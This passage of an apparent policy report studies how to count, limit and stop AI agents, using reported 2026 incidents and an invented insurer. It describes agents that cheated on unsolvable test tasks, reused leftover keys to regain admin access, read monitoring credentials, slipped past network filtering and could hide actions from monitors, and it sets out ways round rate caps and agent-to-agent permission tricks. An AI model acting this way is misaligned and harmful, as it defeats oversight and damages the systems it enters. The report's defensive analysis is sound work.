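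OpenAI's shutdown of the model family missed a checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training. By 23 July staff had reported all the family's workloads shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it reported finding the checkpoint still running with little traffic. OpenAI doesn't describe any harm from it. A complete list would clearly have helped here, and a list of model versions would have been enough. That list would be far shorter than a list of agents and would change much less often.

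Stopping the agents didn't end the danger, because other agents could still use what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Responders therefore need a list of accounts and keys, which stay in place long enough to count, at least as much as they need a list of agents.

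Credentials that expire quickly can partly make up for an incomplete count of agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends them, along with least privilege and closer monitoring of software accounts. If a key expires after an hour, an agent that responders have missed loses its access within the hour unless it can renew the key. Some of the tokens the agents obtained from OpenAI's software store were valid for a year.

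On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI now plans a tool that would let responders halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or test. Responders would still stop agents by class, but much faster.

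### Would a full count have helped?

OpenAI had better information about these agents than most companies have about theirs, because it had started them, given each one its task and kept transcripts of their work. A perfect count on 11 July would not have raised an alarm, because the attackers were among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched and expected to be running. It would have revealed a problem only if extra agents had appeared.

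OpenAI needed to know what the agents were doing, and a count can't substitute for that. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames OpenAI's monitoring, which never alerted the researchers running the test that their agents were doing something dangerous. An observer who had read a single page of the message board would have had good reason to stop the test without knowing how many agents were using it, whereas the count of 20,000 alone would have given no reason to worry.

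An agent's task was also a clue to whether it needed watching. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and those with larger budgets had longer to look. A monitor could have covered most of the trouble by concentrating on agents with unsolved tasks, who were roughly a fifth of the total if each task had about the same number of agents. But OpenAI worked out this pattern only afterwards.

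OpenAI has since extended software that reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about cheating. But an attack is easier to recognise after studying it for a month, and Wijk and colleagues didn't test the claim.

Better detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because on 27 June staff detected the activity and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule may matter more. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

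An inventory is even more useful to a company that didn't launch its agents centrally, because it has to find an agent before it can monitor it. OpenAI could block ExploitGym because it knew about the test and controlled the computers running it. If an employee at Tarn had set up the faulty agent on a personal laptop, Tarn could cancel the sales key but couldn't stop the agent, and might not even know whom to ask.

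### Eighty-four days in Australia

A smaller incident shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed when its owner has the records but doesn't examine them. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had been researching medical spending and found a way around the site's blocks (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The site holds statistics rather than patients' records, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached personal data.

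The government's systems didn't detect the access. OpenAI discovered it in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity that it began partly because of the Hugging Face attack, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws mainly on the *Guardian* and OpenAI's own account, gives enough dates to break down the delay:

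- about eight weeks from the access until OpenAI discovered it in mid-August
- almost four weeks until OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September
- one day until someone read the email, which had gone to a public inbox that staff checked once a day
- four more days until the agency that runs the site told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency

Counting agents would not have shortened any of these delays. The number of agents involved is unclear, since press accounts describe one agent and OpenAI refers to its "models", but nobody needed that number to act. In the first eight weeks, OpenAI had records that it hadn't reviewed. In the next four, it knew about the access and was still investigating. OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating, and that it should have shared its early findings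 sooner.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link. The cases differ, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI needed its help to cancel the credentials. Still, the comparison suggests a company should warn a victim as soon as it knows whose systems its agents have entered. If OpenAI had waited for a reliable count, it would have warned Hugging Face about five weeks later. In Australia, investigators were still trying to find out in late September whether the agent had affected three other government health-related websites, and an earlier warning would have let them start while the evidence was fresher.

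### Stopping a faulty agent automatically

Few companies seem prepared to stop an agent without human help. In the Guild.ai survey, 96.4% of respondents were confident in their inventory of agents, but only 31% said their organisation could stop a faulty agent automatically. So at least 65% were confident they knew which agents they had but couldn't stop a faulty one automatically. Guild.ai has a commercial interest in this finding, and the other 69% may include companies whose staff can stop an agent within a minute of noticing a problem.

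However, an agent can do a lot of damage before a person acts. If Tarn took as long to stop its renewal agent as OpenAI took to begin stopping its tests on 19 July, the agent could send about 4,000 wrong letters, given a long enough customer list.

When software decides which agents are faulty and stops them automatically, it can stop working agents by mistake. If it wrongly stopped one run in a thousand, Tarn would lose 15 of its 15,000 daily instances. Most could start again. But if an agent were stopped after paying a claim and before recording the payment, Tarn might pay the claim twice. Tarn could reduce this risk by having the software first withdraw the agent's permission to send mail or money, and shut it down only after someone has checked how far it got.

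## Which limits could be enforced

Few companies can stop a faulty agent automatically, but a limit can reduce the damage before anyone knows which agent is at fault. A limit works only if a person or program can refuse the next start, action or payment.

| Limit | Who could enforce it | What they must count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instances | The deployer, or the platform that starts them | Every running copy, on every platform | Agents start somewhere else, or fewer agents do more |
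| Actions per minute | The deployer, a marketplace, or the system that receives the requests | Requests from each key or account | One action may do all the harm, and a shared key can hide a runaway agent |
| Spending or tokens | The model provider, the cloud company or the deployer | Charges to each account | A very harmful action may cost almost nothing |
| Sub-agents and their permissions | The platform that starts them | The running descendants of each agent | A sub-agent gets a more powerful agent to act for it |
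| No more agents than monitoring covers | The deployer | Agents whose logs reach the monitor | The monitor receives the logs but misses the harm |

States aren't in the table because agents' requests don't pass through them. A state could order any party in the table to impose a limit, and then audit that party.

### Counting requests instead of agents

Limits on rate and spending are easier to enforce than a cap on the number of agents. An employee can start an agent on any laptop without telling anyone, but the agent still has to send requests to a model and present a credential to every company system it uses. Software at either point can count the requests made with each key and refuse any above the limit until the next minute or hour begins. These limits work equally well on agents that are missing from the inventory.

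Suppose Tarn, the invented insurer, had limited its renewal agent to 60 letters an hour. That wouldn't have prevented the original mistake, which involved only 60 letters. But if the agent had been working through a long customer list for five and a half hours, about as long as OpenAI took to begin stopping its tests in July, it would have sent 330 wrong letters instead of about 4,000.

Shared keys can make a rate limit too loose to stop a runaway agent. Eighty deployments use the sales key, so if each may need to send 60 letters an hour, Tarn has to set the key's limit at 4,800. A runaway agent sending a letter every five seconds would send only 720 an hour, so the limit would never stop it. A tight rate limit therefore requires a way to tell agents apart, such as an account for each, but not a list of them.

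A cap on numbers doesn't always require a list either. To enforce a cap of 200, a platform can add one to a counter whenever an instance starts, subtract one when it finishes, and refuse to start another while the count is at 200. But in a survey of 107 enterprises by the technology news site VentureBeat, the median enterprise ran three platforms for coordinating agents (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). A cap of 200 on each would allow 600 agents in total, plus any outside all three. To cap the total, the company would have to find those outside agents and combine the counts.

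A numerical cap needs a list of agents if it covers a whole company or country, but not if it covers a single platform. An agent may also get around a rate limit by finding a route that avoids the counter. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection, through which an attacker could send it messages. They recommend restricting each agent to an approved list of services.

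A marketplace can limit the speed of agents that belong to other companies. Suppose thousands of customers' agents all switch to the cheapest insurer on the same morning. The insurer raises its price to cope, and the agents all move to the next one. Reid and colleagues compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a temporary fall of roughly $1 trillion in the value of US shares. They suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, as well as automatic pauses like those on stock exchanges. They admit the thresholds are difficult to choose. For shared resources, they want the operator to keep the thresholds secret, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.

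### Spending limits and VentureBeat's survey

A spending limit is similar, except that the counter records money or tokens. In VentureBeat's survey, 30% of enterprises relied on budget caps or throttling built into their platforms, and 25% had built their own gateway to intercept runaway agents. A quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models. The remaining 21% had only after-the-fact monitoring, such as logs, so they couldn't stop a runaway agent's spending in real time.

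The respondents included engineers, product managers and data executives. The 21% represents only 22 or 23 enterprises, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points even if the sample was random. The figure was similar for enterprises with at least 10,000 employees (18%) and smaller ones (23%), but the survey was too small to detect a moderate difference.

More than 21% of enterprises may lack a firm limit, because using a cheaper model lowers the bill without capping it. The four answers add up to about 100%, which suggests that each respondent chose one. If so, as many as 46% may have no way to cut off spending, although some may use a second method that the survey didn't record.

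Even a strict spending limit protects a company's money better than its data. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds with one command, which would have added very little to the bill. Spending limits are more useful against agents that repeat a failing task all night or start too many helper agents.

### Three ways around a cap of 1,000

Suppose a state rules that no account may run more than 1,000 agents, hoping to halve the activity of a company like Tarn. Tarn has 2,000 agents that take an average of 200 actions a day each, or 400,000 in total. It could comply in three ways:

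- **Drop the least active.** If the 1,000 least active agents take a tenth of the actions, 360,000 actions a day remain.
- **Merge.** Each of 1,000 agents takes over another's work and permissions, and performs 400 actions a day.
- **Split the account.** Tarn opens a second account in the name of a subsidiary and runs 1,000 agents on each.

The state could instead limit each account to 200,000 actions a day.

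| What Tarn does | Agents | Actions a day with a cap on agents | Actions a day with a cap on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the least active | 1,000 | 360,000 | 200,000 |
| Merges them in pairs | 1,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Splits the account | 2,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The cap on actions works when Tarn merges its agents, but Tarn can evade both caps by splitting its account. To prevent that, the state has to apply the cap to the company behind the accounts. The state then has to identify principals, which is easier than identifying agents because there are far fewer principals and most countries already register companies.

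A model provider could add up the accounts that one customer pays for, but not the customer's accounts with other providers. A cloud company would have even less information, because an agent's harness is a small program, and one rented machine can run hundreds of agents while the models run on someone else's computers. Neither could limit a company that runs an openly released model on its own machines.

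Agents can also get around a cap on actions. An agent that sends 60 letters one by one takes 60 actions, but if it writes a short program to send them all, the harness may record only one action. It is better to count effects in the systems where they occur, which can log letters sent, payments made and records deleted. Tarn could then allow 10,000 calendar entries a day but only 20 deletions.

### Limits on sub-agents

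A limit on sub-agents has to cover all the descendants of the original agent. If each agent may start five others, three generations can add 155 agents to the original one. A platform could instead allow each original agent a total of 20 descendants running at once. To enforce this, it would need to track only that agent's descendants, not every agent in the company.

Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should also shut down everything it started. As a backup, each sub-agent can have a fixed lifespan. A sub-agent with a ten-minute lifespan stops within ten minutes even if it misses the shutdown signal, unless it can extend its own lifespan.

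Sub-agents also need narrower permissions than the agents that start them, but these limits are easy to get around if agents trust one another. At Tarn, a sub-agent that can only read customer records might ask the mail agent to send them to an outside address. The mail agent has permission to send, and language models tend to treat a request from another agent as legitimate. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues want software to check every sensitive action against the authority of the person who began the task. The mail system would then block the email, because nobody had authorised that sub-agent to send anything.

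### No more agents than monitoring covers

A company could also let the number of agents grow only as fast as its capacity to monitor them. The platform would start an agent only if that agent's log reached the monitor, and would delay new agents whenever the monitor fell behind. Since the check happens at each start, the company wouldn't need a full inventory of its agents, but the limit wouldn't cover agents on platforms without the check.

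OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Monitoring can cover an agent and still miss some of its actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

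People also have to investigate the software's alerts. If Anthropic's monitor had raised an alert for one in 10,000 of the decisions it examined in August 2026, staff would have received about 3,200 alerts a day, roughly the load that Okta says security teams already can't keep up with. As with human review, the limit on agents should depend on how many alerts staff can investigate. That limit is likely to be far lower than the number of agents the software can monitor.

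### OpenAI's September pause

A company can also stop a whole class of work without counting the agents that do it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for some kinds of runs, including those that could execute code. It imposed a wider pause in September.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's report that it stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that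 the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The 11 days seem to be counted from the incident, so the wider pause was probably shorter. Training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI said in September that it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

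During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before resuming. The pause therefore seems to have been worthwhile, although the evidence comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could enforce the pause because it controls the computers and can recognise a run that uses tools. Tarn could do the same on its own platforms by withdrawing a tool from every agent. But outsiders had few ways to check OpenAI's pause, since the company decided which models counted as its most capable and when it had met its own conditions.

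### A ceiling on agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes to limit a property of the agent itself. It defines agency along three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences from task to task, whether or not the task calls for them.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking a person.
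- **Goal persistence** is how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

The proposal would measure and adjust each dimension inside the model. As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers would train a simple program, known as a probe, to estimate an agent's persistence, for example, from these numbers. A second probe would find the direction in which to shift the activations to raise or lower that estimate:

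new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A controller would adjust the strength until the first probe's reading matched a target between −1 and 1. Regulators could then enforce the ceiling, require tests before release, and set lower limits for sensitive uses. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings.

This approach builds on work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of a user's age, gender, education and social status. Agency may be harder to measure than these traits because it shows only over many steps. According to the paper, the approach still needs testing on different kinds of agents and tasks.

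Those tests would first have to separate agency from ability. A persistent agent and a skilful one may both finish a long task, so a probe trained on successful runs could measure skill instead. Researchers could compare agents that do a task equally well when nothing goes wrong but differ in how soon they give up when blocked. Lowering the setting for persistence should then make an agent give up sooner without making it worse at tasks where nothing blocks it.

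A reading of 0.5 would also have to mean much the same in every model, or a common ceiling would be stricter for some models than for others. The proposal defines one unit as one standard deviation of the probe's readings on a set of test tasks. That puts the readings on a common scale, but a one-unit change could still correspond to a much larger change in behaviour in one model than in another.

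Finally, the readings would have to predict harm. The paper suggests that agents in critical infrastructure might need high persistence for reliability, with low rigidity and little independence. But persistence can be dangerous. In the September incident, OpenAI's agent tried other search engines when its own search tool returned irrelevant results, and kept looking for another route when those requests failed. A ceiling on one combined score could allow a very persistent agent if its other scores were low, so regulators would probably need a separate ceiling for each dimension.

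The test would also have to include the harness. If a model stops after two attempts but its harness restarts it a hundred times, the agent as a whole is persistent even though the model's reading is low. Model providers would have to do most of the enforcement, because the controller needs access to the model's activations. Anyone running an openly released model could leave the controller out.

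### What limits cost

Limits delay useful work as well as harmful work, and the delay depends heavily on where a company sets them. Tarn normally starts 25 instances a minute. Suppose a storm doubles that to 50 for an hour. With a limit of 30 a minute, 1,200 tasks are waiting when the hour ends, and Tarn needs four more hours to clear them. With a limit of 40, only 600 are waiting, and they take 40 minutes. Security and safety requirements can also cause delays. In August, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and in November it said that its safety requirements were slowing the release of models.

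A company that limits itself may also lose out to rivals that don't. Reid and colleagues expect this where companies share a resource. If Tarn's agents make fewer requests to a busy repair-booking service, other insurers' agents will take the free appointments, and the service will be as crowded as before. They conclude that voluntary restraint won't work there and that the operator must enforce quotas on everyone. They cite research on shared resources such as fisheries and pastures, which found that users could sustain them with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rose with repeated violations. This argument is weaker for limits that protect a company from its own agents, because rivals gain almost nothing if Tarn allows only 20 deletions a day.

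Defenders may suffer most from a general cap, because attackers won't obey it. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model time, and a budget meant for ordinary work could have stopped it partway. A company can keep a separate allowance for emergencies, but it has to guard the key closely, because an intruder who stole it would have the same exemption.

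An intruder could also use a limit to block legitimate work. At the 5,000 operations a minute that Okta assumes, an agent with Tarn's sales key could use up the key's hourly limit of 4,800 letters in less than a minute. The other deployments that share the key then couldn't send anything until the next hour. If each deployment had its own account and allowance, the intruder could block only the one whose key it had stolen.
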